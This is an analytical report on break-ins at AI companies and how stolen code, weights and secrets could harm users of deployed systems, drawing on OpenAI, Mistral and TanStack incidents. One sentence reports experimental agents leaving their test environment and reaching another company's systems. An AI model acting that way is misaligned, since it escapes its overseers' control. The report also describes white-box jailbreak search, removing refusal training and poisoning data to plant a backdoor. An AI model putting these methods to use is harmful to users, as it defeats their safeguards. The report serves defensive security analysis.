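# Remote break-ins at AI companies: theft of source code and model weights, and what it does to the deployed system

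## What an intruder can take from an AI company, and how theft reaches the running system

In a remote break-in at an AI company, an intruder uses a network connection from outside to get into the computers where the company develops, stores and runs its models. The intruder usually wants to copy the programs that build the model, the model itself, customers' data, or the passwords and keys to other systems. Security engineers call the unauthorised copying of data out of a network exfiltration.

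An intruder who copies an AI company's source code or model weights leaves the originals in place, so the company's chatbot keeps working. Whether its users are at risk depends on what the intruder copied and what they do next.

Google's threat analysts reported in September 2026 that attackers were targeting companies' proprietary models, source code, prompts and research, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. According to a later Bloomberg story relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, in some cases reached partly built models,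 though this does not prove that they copied them.

### What sits on the servers

Source code is the set of human-written programs that train, test, serve and safeguard a model. Engineers keep it in repositories, which also store the history of every change. A thief who copies a repository learns the company's training methods, the rules of its filters, the names of its internal systems, and sometimes a password left in a file. The stolen material can also embarrass the company. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that a hacker who got into the music generator Suno gave journalists material indicating which websites the company had scraped for songs. Suno answered that the incident mostly involved outdated code.

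Training data is of mixed value to a thief. RAND, the American policy research organisation, noted in its 2024 study of weight theft that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief could get much of it elsewhere. An intruder who can change the data is more dangerous than one who can only copy it, because changing the data can change the next model.

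Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in the memory of the machines that serve users, describes the weights as the developer's whole investment in "a compact, executable form". It starts with those machines because training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving is spread over rented processors, shared data centres and many locations, where the same weight files stay unchanged through millions of requests.

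The serving system also holds what users type. Attackers stole prompts for months from three companies that host models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

The build and release pipeline is the automated machinery that turns source code into finished programs, tests them and ships them to users. It signs them with a code-signing certificate, the key a company uses to prove that an app or update is its own. An intruder gains little from copying the pipeline's scripts but a great deal from controlling the pipeline, because any code they put into it is released under the company's name.

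Intruders can also steal secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or a program into a system. Thieves collect them in bulk. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google found one server on which attackers were managing more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Some thieves use them to run up charges on a victim's computing and AI accounts. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled cases in 2026 in which these charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). For users of a deployed system (the model together with its serving code, instructions, filters and apps), the more important risk is that a stolen secret can let an intruder who could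 only read the system's files change them.

### Why the code is not the model

Training code produces a model's weights when it is run over the training data on a very large number of processors. A thief who took every code repository but nothing else would have to repeat that training to get the weights. RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and rumours that GPT-4 used more than ten terabytes of training data. These figures are for 2023 models, but they show roughly how much money and data the thief would still need.

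A thief with the weights has much less work to do. Running a language model means turning the input into numbers, multiplying them by one table of weights after another in a fixed order, and reading off the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program that does this is short, but the tables are very large. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is the plan by which the tables fit together. Many engineers know it, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize and leak. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the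 weights. Most of the other tools needed are available as public software for running language models.

Theft of code can be as serious as theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of stolen methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that a weight file lets an adversary use one model at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the adversary builds afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had stolen this method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained a lasting advantage in making any model usable. The study also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year's worth of such methods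 is worth roughly as much as tripling one's hardware.

The advantage depends on having the hardware. A criminal with a stolen training method and no data centre can do little with it except sell it to someone who has one. How code and weights rank therefore depends on the thief, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say.

The ranking is different again for people using the deployed system. They lose nothing directly if a rival later trains a better model, but they may be harmed by the theft of a single file, such as the rules of a safety filter or a configuration script containing a live key. A partial theft of code can therefore be serious, even though a partial theft of weights mostly is not. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that part of a model is far less valuable to the thief than all of it.

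A thief who copies only a model's weights does not get the product's hidden instructions, connected tools, filters or monitoring, which run as separate software. Some of these would be useful to a thief who wanted to sell a rival chatbot, but one who wanted the model without its filters would not need them.

### Distillation imitates a model from outside

News reports about "stolen" models often concern distillation, which involves no intrusion. An imitator sends a model many questions through its public interface, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original, and the imitator needs the computing power and skill to train it. Another technique, model extraction, is an attempt to work out the original model's weights from its answers.

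RAND listed both as ways to steal weights because its study also covered mimicry. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers only attackers who want the weights themselves. The narrower scope is more useful here because someone who distils a model through an ordinary account gains no secrets, source code or foothold on any server, and so cannot change what other users receive.

A thief with stolen cloud keys could distil a model at somebody else's expense, which would be both a break-in and distillation. In October and November 2026, an attacker tried to steal cloud credentials from the AI search company Perplexity to use two frontier models through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

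### How an intrusion runs, and who runs it

RAND listed 38 ways an intruder could get at model weights, not all of them digital. The ordinary ones are risks at every company: outdated software, employees who fall for phishing messages, and exposed passwords. An intruder can also use a software supply-chain attack, tampering with a tool that many organisations use in order to enter all of them at once.

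An intruder often lands first on a laptop or test server that holds little of value except credentials. The intruder uses these to reach other machines in the same organisation, which security engineers call lateral movement. Suno's hacker claimed to have done this, moving from one employee's infected machine to the credentials for the company's code store and cloud services. Each step can look like an employee logging in.

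The intruder must then exfiltrate the data, and weights are much larger than code. The repositories that thieves took from the French developer Mistral in May 2026 came to about 5 gigabytes, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. The two-terabyte model in the earlier calculation is 400 times larger. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts this size as an advantage for the defender, along with the predictability of a model server's work, which is mostly matrix multiplication and text. The attacker's advantage is that users make a huge number of calls to a popular model every day, and stolen data can leave among the answers.

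Some intruders stay after taking what they came for, and RAND noted that most of the well-resourced groups that specialise in this persist for years before anyone discovers them. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a suspected North Korean group gave its access tokens names that referred to Microsoft's Copilot assistant so that they would look legitimate. A long stay matters for the deployed system because the intruder also gets every new version of the code and every new key.

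Intruders have different motives. Criminals want money, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks' investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated group for the first of two intrusions. States want capability and intelligence, and RAND ranks attackers on five levels, with the most capable states at the top. *CloakLM* observes that a competitor could serve a stolen model at almost no cost beyond the computing, and the competitor could buy that model from a criminal instead of stealing it. Insiders already have access, so theft by an insider is not strictly a remote break-in, but a bribed or careless employee can supply the password that an outsider uses to start one. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but broadly agreed that the insider threat was serious.

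Since 2026 the list has included autonomous AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a chain of actions by itself. In September Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In November it reported that attackers had, for the first time, automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved. That finding came from one exposed server whose operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so it does not show that agents are breaking into AI developers.

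The attempt on Perplexity is a more relevant case. By the company's account, an agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and used more than 40 throwaway accounts and roughly 290 relay addresses, so that no single account showed all of the probing. The attempt went on for two weeks and got nothing. The rate of requests fits the remark by Google's analysts that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity".

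An intruding AI agent may not belong to a criminal. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that its own experimental agents left their test environment in July 2026 and reached parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop, includes preparing for AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them.

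### Five routes from theft to harm

Security engineers classify damage by the property it breaks. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when people need it. Copying code or weights breaks only confidentiality. Users of a deployed system mostly notice losses of integrity or availability, when the system gives answers that someone has tampered with or gives none at all. Both RAND studies concentrate on confidentiality and largely set aside the other two properties. That is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but it leaves open how a loss of confidentiality leads to a loss of integrity or availability.

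Theft can affect the running system in five ways. A thief can log in with stolen secrets and make changes, search stolen code for flaws, use copied weights, or slip altered code, data or updates into what users receive. The fifth is the company's emergency response, which can interrupt the service by itself.

Larkfield, an invented company, runs an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses in several hundred hospitals. As safeguards, Larkfield has trained the model to refuse questions about how to poison someone, uses a filter to check each answer, and has staff monitor the logs. An intruder gets into a developer's laptop and, over the following weeks, copies secrets, then the code repositories, then the model weights.

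One of the secrets is a key to the system where Larkfield keeps the assistant's standing instructions, the hidden text that the model reads before every conversation. The intruder logs in and deletes the line that requires a warning near the maximum dose. The change affects every hospital from the next question onwards. The intruder needs no machine learning or malicious software, and the log shows a valid key being used as permitted. This is the shortest of the five routes and the easiest to close, because the key stops working once Larkfield revokes it, but an intruder can do a lot before then. In one of Mandiant's cases, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before the victim cut off access.

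Suppose Larkfield has revoked the key. The intruder still has the source code, and learns from it that the output filter checks an answer's text but skips any attached table. A month later, the intruder uses an ordinary customer account to get a table containing material the filter should have blocked. Changing passwords doesn't prevent this, because the flaw remains until someone repairs it.

Reading code for flaws used to take time and scarce skill. The server that Google found in November automatically compared the code of popular web applications before and after a repair, located the flaw, drafted an attack and ran it. Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no repair, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. None of this is evidence about code stolen from AI companies, and some of the apparent threat is not real, since hundreds of attacks published after two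 repairs in October did not work. Stolen code also goes out of date, and plenty of sound security software is public and no weaker for it. The risk is in code that is safe only while no outsider has read it, and Larkfield can use the same tools to check its own code first.

An intruder who steals the weights can mount a white-box attack, which is one developed with full access to the model's parameters. On a private copy, the intruder can calculate how each small change in a question shifts the answer and search for a wording that defeats the refusals, with no limit on attempts and no monitoring by Larkfield. The intruder can then use that wording on the deployed assistant. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious actors may use openly released models in this way to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor and control them.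 A stolen copy is more useful for this than a similar model because it is identical to the deployed one, at least until Larkfield changes it.

The intruder could also skip Larkfield's assistant and run the stolen copy. Further training can undo the refusal training in the weights, and the filter and monitoring remain on Larkfield's servers. A copy retrained this way will explain poisons to anyone who asks, and Larkfield cannot recall it. This may be the most serious item on the list, but the harm falls on other people. The deployed system works exactly as before, so the nurses notice nothing. Arguments about weight theft often fail to distinguish this harm from harm to the people who use the deployed system.

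If the intruder has write access to the repository or the pipeline, they can use Larkfield's own updates to cause harm. They can add a small change among the day's other changes, and the pipeline will build it, sign it and send it to every hospital as a genuine update. They can also alter some training examples so that the next version of the model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger. For example, the assistant might understate the danger of one drug whenever a question uses its brand name. Both changes remain after Larkfield revokes the stolen key. The repository's history records the altered code, so a colleague may question it, but a few odd training examples among millions are much harder to spot.

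Tampering of this general kind also happens at real companies. CNews reported that attackers compromised software packages belonging to Mistral in May 2026. In intrusions at cryptocurrency platforms, the group that named its tokens after Copilot changed a coding assistant's settings so that starting the assistant downloaded a backdoor.

Finally, Larkfield discovers the intrusion. It does not know which keys the intruder has or what the intruder has changed, so it has to revoke every key, replace the signing certificate, take servers down for inspection, and stop all releases. Hospital systems that connect with an old key lose their connection. Apps signed with the old certificate may not start until somebody updates them. The nurses have no assistant for a day or two, even if the intruder never altered anything.

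OpenAI faced a mild form of this in May 2026. It replaced its certificates after an intrusion, and users of its Mac apps had to install new versions or the apps would stop updating or launching. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosting companies, similarly dropped the three hosts where prompts had been stolen and removed 125 of its connections from the list eligible for its zero-data-retention option, according to The Hacker News. Such interruptions require nothing further from the intruder, and a careful company will cause them sooner than a careless one. Larkfield could spare the hospitals an interruption by replacing its keys one system at a time, but the intruder could still get in with any key it had not yet replaced.

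## Two intrusions at OpenAI, 2023 and 2026

Two real intrusions at OpenAI went less far than the one at Larkfield, where the intruder took secrets, code and weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum and copied details of what employees had written about their work. In July 2026 three security researchers, looking for weaknesses to report, gained enough access to read the company's code and propose a change to it.

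### The staff forum, 2023

The New York Times revealed the first intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened, and other papers reprinted or summarised its report. According to one reprint, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), two people familiar with the incident said the hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach source code either. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker apparently got no training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

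The hacker took design details but no algorithms, probably because the forum held discussions of the methods and not the programs themselves. Such discussions can still help a rival. If an engineer writes that an approach failed after a month's work, a rival who reads the message can avoid repeating that work. How much this hacker learned is not public. Two years later Reuters reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI answered that the hacker had reached only those channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, that were open to the whole company. If so, the most closely held projects were probably safe, but any employee's login would have been enough to read everything the hacker read.

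Executives told staff about the break-in at a meeting in OpenAI's San Francisco offices in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). ITPro reports that they did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian summary of the Times report, says the executives saw no threat to national security and so did not inform the FBI either.

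The first reason holds for customers, who have nothing to change or watch for if their data is safe. But it does not address the theft of methods, which a rival developer could use. The second reason is meant to address that possibility, and it depends on the executives having identified the hacker correctly. They made that judgement without the FBI, which is better able than a company to trace a hacker to a foreign government.

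Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, objected that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies out. According to ITPro, he argued that a state such as China could have got into the same messaging systems just as easily. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in. The Blaze reports that he later called the episode a "major security incident" on a podcast. It also cites TechCrunch's view that what the hacker took was minor compared with what they could have reached, such as models in progress.

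OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He says it dismissed him for speaking up. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

OpenAI's executives and Aschenbrenner could agree on what the hacker took and still disagree about the incident, because the executives were judging the damage from one theft while Aschenbrenner was judging how hard the next one would be. If the hacker was a lone individual, the stolen material was less likely to reach a rival state. But that would also mean the break-in did not require a state's resources, which makes the weakness look worse.

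### From a user forum to the code, July 2026

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron carried out the second intrusion. Hacktron, a security start-up, had spent some months looking for flaws at leading AI companies. The intrusion became widely known on 18 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Mint reprinted the story as *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

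Accounts of the date differ. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the work to 23 and 24 June. That cannot be right, because Claude Opus 5, the Anthropic model that the researchers say made the break-in possible, came out on 24 July. According to the hour-by-hour timeline in the researchers' own post, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they began examining the forum's software on 23 July and took control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July, late evening on the 24th in California. Deutscher's dates are therefore probably about a month too early.

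OpenAI runs a public user forum on Discourse, another company's software. A component that processed uploaded images had a flaw that its developers had fixed about a year earlier, but the forum was still running a version without the fix. The researchers used the flaw to get into the forum's server, where they found users' sign-in tokens.

Users could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a fault in OpenAI's own login system, the forum's tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, can connect to GitHub, a service that stores code, and to other services. Through an employee's account, the researchers could therefore reach OpenAI's private GitHub repositories and read files by asking ChatGPT for them.

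To prove it, they had the assistant open a pull request, a proposed change that goes into the code only if somebody accepts it. The request, which nobody accepted, would have added Hacktron's name and links to two of the researchers' X accounts to a documentation file.

This is ordinary lateral movement. The forum was a place for users to chat, and a company could reasonably have considered protecting it a low priority. It became important only because a login there was also valid on other systems.

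Claude got much of the credit in headlines, which is partly fair. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, an older model, Opus 4.8, found that the image component lacked certain fixes, but Mint reports that its attack code did not work at first. Opus 5 produced code that did. The researchers did the rest by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They had chosen the forum after studying OpenAI's services because they suspected that its login could get them further into the company's systems. They also had a version of Claude with looser restrictions, which Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners.

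Still, Claude did the part that needed the rarest skill. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the Journal that until the previous year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such bugs. The restricted accounts are not a firm barrier either. ThreatDown, another security firm, said people could buy illicit access to such accounts in online forums for as little as $800.

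### Fourteen hours

The researchers sent OpenAI a report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July, after they had taken over the forum but before they had entered any employee's account. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered the employee accounts and made their pull request. They added this to the report, wrote to friends at OpenAI on X, and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report. The researchers had continued for hours after that report, although Tom's Hardware says they stopped and reported as soon as they gained access.

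OpenAI responded within fourteen hours, which is quick and counts in its favour. But that time is counted from when somebody reported the fault, and a criminal would not have reported it. The login fault existed before 25 July, and the public accounts do not establish for how long. Even while a report was waiting to be handled, the researchers had time to get from the forum to the company's code.

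OpenAI said it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Hacktron's larger claims are compatible with this, because they mostly describe what the researchers could have done, while OpenAI described what they did. Hacktron sells security services, so it has a reason to overstate what was possible. But OpenAI has confirmed the essential points, that there was a fault on its own side and that outsiders saw into private repositories.

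Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times report. He later apologised, and on 1 September OpenAI paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

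OpenAI had some reason to be annoyed. Its programme explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse-hosted forum, and it said it was paying for the fault on its own side, not for what the researchers did to Discourse. A company cannot reasonably invite strangers to attack a supplier's servers. But the rule would have stopped only researchers who obeyed it from entering through the forum, because a criminal would have ignored it.

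### What the repository held

The Journal reported that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", which became the most widely repeated phrase from its story. The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's architecture, who told the Journal that the repository contained the methods that make the company's models faster and more efficient, but was not thought to contain model weights. Hacktron's researchers did not make this claim. They avoided sensitive files and said they knew the repository's name, "Monorepo", but could not be certain what it was for.

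Answering questions from Reuters in November, OpenAI said that the monorepo did not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls.

These two accounts agree more than they conflict. In both, the weights were stored outside the monorepo. OpenAI said that "much" of its most sensitive work was held separately, so some of it may have been in the monorepo. Even without the critical details of the current models, the repository could contain plenty that a rival would like to read. The unnamed sources may know the contents better than an outsider could, but nobody can check their claims. The safest conclusion is that the researchers could read a large body of valuable code, and that how much of OpenAI's advantage it contained is in dispute.

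### Why one account opened so much

A monorepo is a single repository that holds most of an organisation's code. Monorepos are common, and they let engineers find and reuse each other's work or correct the same mistake everywhere at once. The security drawback is that someone with permission to read one project may be able to read them all.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the company's practices, reports that some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT was launched in late 2022. According to the Indian Express, which carried the Reuters story at length, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The employees who complained argued that outsiders, including foreign governments,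 could get hold of the company's technology with relative ease.

Hacktron's break-in confirmed this point. The login fault let the researchers pass as an OpenAI employee, but they could see so much because the employee's account had broad access. If the account could have opened only the files its owner needed for the week's work, the same fault would have exposed a small part of the code.

The five people also said that the monorepo's size and disorder may once have deterred attackers, because a stranger would have struggled to find anything in it. The pull request was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of the scale, since GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and discussion threads in a single sequence. But AI agents can now sift through that much material, and the AI assistant that gave the intruders access to the files could also have helped them search.

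In a criminal case from October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documentation about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet tested the allegations. Alfozan was an insider, but an outsider with his login would have had access to the same tool.

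OpenAI had earlier let only vetted employees discuss its o1 model during development and kept critical systems offline, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. If both reports are accurate, OpenAI closely guarded some projects and its most important machines while leaving a lot of everyday code open to its staff. These priorities are defensible for a company worried mainly about losing its weights, but they do less to protect ChatGPT users, who can be harmed through everyday code.

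Research documentation was also a concern, because OpenAI had kept much of it on GitHub and Slack. The company and one of Reuters' sources said it had since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, which employees often modified for their own purposes. OpenAI said it now regularly reviews their security. Its spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, called the company one of the most targeted organisations in the world. She said it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions were evidence that the security programme was "doing its job".

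The evidence for that last claim is mixed. OpenAI repaired the fault within a day, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work as the start of a longer hardening effort. But outsiders found the fault, and employees had been complaining about broad access for years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the engineers "found a number of serious issues" once they looked, which suggests that the August work was useful but also that OpenAI had left serious issues unaddressed for years.

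### Speed against security

Some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense.

A serious argument for this is that researchers who have to ask permission to read a colleague's code will read less of it, and some useful ideas come from reading things for no particular reason. The field grew out of universities, where people discussed their methods openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs. A company that locks everything down may also fall behind one that does not, and its secrets would then be worth little. Delays could also complicate the very large stock-market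 flotations that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning.

The main problem with the argument is that a lead is valuable only while rivals cannot copy it. If a well-equipped rival can read OpenAI's methods soon after its researchers write them down, OpenAI's progress also speeds up the rival. This is presumably what Aschenbrenner meant by the title of his memo. The strength of this objection depends on how often such thefts succeed, which is hard for the victims to know.

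A late release is also obvious to everyone at the company, whereas a theft may go unnoticed for years, and some of the harm falls on users or other countries. A company under competitive pressure is therefore likely to spend too little on security, even if its leaders are sensible and well informed.

Two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the Times report that DT Next reprinted. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

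DePue's argument about speed does not excuse everything that went wrong in July. It explains the broad access to the monorepo much better than it explains the login fault. Restricting who can read the monorepo would slow people down, though how much is debatable. Making a forum login work only on the forum would hardly have slowed OpenAI's researchers, and the company made that change less than a day after learning of the fault.

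Handling outside reports promptly does not slow research either. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled in the official programme until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, wrote to people he knew at OpenAI and to Stuckey, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid $500. Hacktron's researchers had also written to friends at the company.

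### Which routes to users were open in July 2026

There is no public evidence that a criminal used the path Hacktron found. The analysis below therefore covers what an intruder with the same access might have done to ChatGPT users, based on the five routes from theft to harm.

**Stolen secrets** were the most direct route open to an intruder. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, anyone who logged in to the forum, not only employees, could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. An intruder could then have read the user's past conversations and perhaps any email the user had connected. Pedhapati also said that the hack could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack, where the 2023 hacker had found design details. This would have harmed people one account at a time, without changing how ChatGPT behaved for everyone else. To change that, an intruder would have needed a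 key to the systems that run ChatGPT, and it is not public whether the repository or the employees' accounts contained one.

**Flaws in the code.** The intruder could read code and so could also look for flaws in it, but how useful this would be depends on what was in the monorepo. The most useful programs would have been those that filter ChatGPT's answers or check who is logged in, and it is not public whether the monorepo held them. The researchers read files through ChatGPT, which may be a slow way to copy a very large repository, but an intruder who knew what to ask for would not need all of it.

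**Copied weights.** As far as anyone has said, the intrusion gave no access to the weights. OpenAI and the Journal's sources agree that they were not in the monorepo. A patient intruder might have used the code to find a way into other systems, but Hacktron stopped long before that point, so its work doesn't show whether this was possible.

**Altered code.** The researchers could propose a change but did not get one accepted, and an intruder would have had to get a harmful one past review. The fate of Hacktron's pull request is weak evidence that review works, because the request carried the company's name and was meant to attract attention. A malicious change would have come from a trusted colleague's account and looked like that colleague's usual work. The researchers had also compromised several employees' accounts, so much would have depended on whether OpenAI's rules let one of them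 approve what another had proposed. Nobody outside the company knows whether such a change would have got through.

**Emergency response** was the only one of the five that occurred, and its effects were mild. OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and sessions, so some people presumably had to log in again. The larger interruption was inside the company, where Brockman told a quarter of the production engineers that their projects were on hold.

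## The poisoned software library that reached Mistral AI and OpenAI, May 2026

Two months before Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code through a user forum, criminals got into some of it by tampering with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Programmers at other companies installed the tampered software, and the infected machines included two belonging to OpenAI employees and one belonging to a developer at Mistral AI. At Mistral, the attackers went on to contaminate the software that its customers install. Sellers then offered a large collection of what they said was Mistral's internal code.

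### How the attackers used TanStack's own release process

Programmers build most applications partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. One command downloads a package and all the other packages it needs, and hardly anyone reads the code first. TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

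On 10 May 2026 an outsider sent TanStack a pull request that looked harmless. The project's automated checks ran code hidden in the request, which put altered files in a cache that the release process also used. Nobody had to accept the request for this to work. When the maintainers accepted unrelated changes the next day, the release process loaded the altered files, and the attackers' code ran with permission to publish. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's own account.

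The attackers published the poisoned packages through TanStack's own release process, without stealing an npm password, so the packages appeared under the project's genuine identity. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the packages also had a valid provenance certificate, a signed record of where and how a program was built. A customer who checked the certificate would have correctly learned that the packages came from TanStack, but not that they had been tampered with.

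The malware ran as soon as someone installed one of the packages. It collected keys to cloud services, GitHub tokens and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. It then looked for other packages the victim could publish and republished them with a copy of itself inside. Researchers call this worm, a program that spreads by itself, Mini Shai-Hulud. According to Clubic, it also hid in the settings of two programming tools, so deleting the package did not remove it.

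Outside researchers noticed the bad versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring missed them, and the project admitted that the attack could have gone on far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. The campaign still contaminated more than 170 packages that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

### Why attackers go after developers

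A developer's machine usually holds copies of the company's code and keys to its cloud accounts, and sometimes credentials for releasing its software. The developer also installs strangers' programs on it every week. A company can forbid its accountants to install anything, but its programmers couldn't work under the same rule.

Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust told SiliconANGLE that developers' workstations now have "the same strategic value as domain controllers", the servers that manage logins across a company's network. Companies guard those servers more closely than a laptop on which someone is trying out a new editor extension.

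GitHub itself lost code this way in the same month. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) reports that attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories after an employee installed a poisoned extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. According to Sophos, a security firm, the extension collected access tokens from the editor, which the attackers used to copy the repositories. GitHub said that customers' data and the code they store on its platform were unaffected. That matters to OpenAI, which keeps private repositories there. Agnidipta Sarkar of ColorTokens, another security firm, was more worried about what the thieves could learn from GitHub's own code, including how it handles logins. He advised companies to replace all their GitHub credentials, which is a lot of work to guard against a possibility, though stolen code does carry that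 risk.

TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the TanStack attack, also claimed responsibility for the GitHub theft. It became prominent in late 2025 by repeating one procedure. The group breaks into a project that makes a tool for programmers and hides malware in the tool. When people who publish their own tools install it, the malware steals their publishing credentials. In March 2026 the group compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 language models. The security firm CloudSEK found that this attack had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

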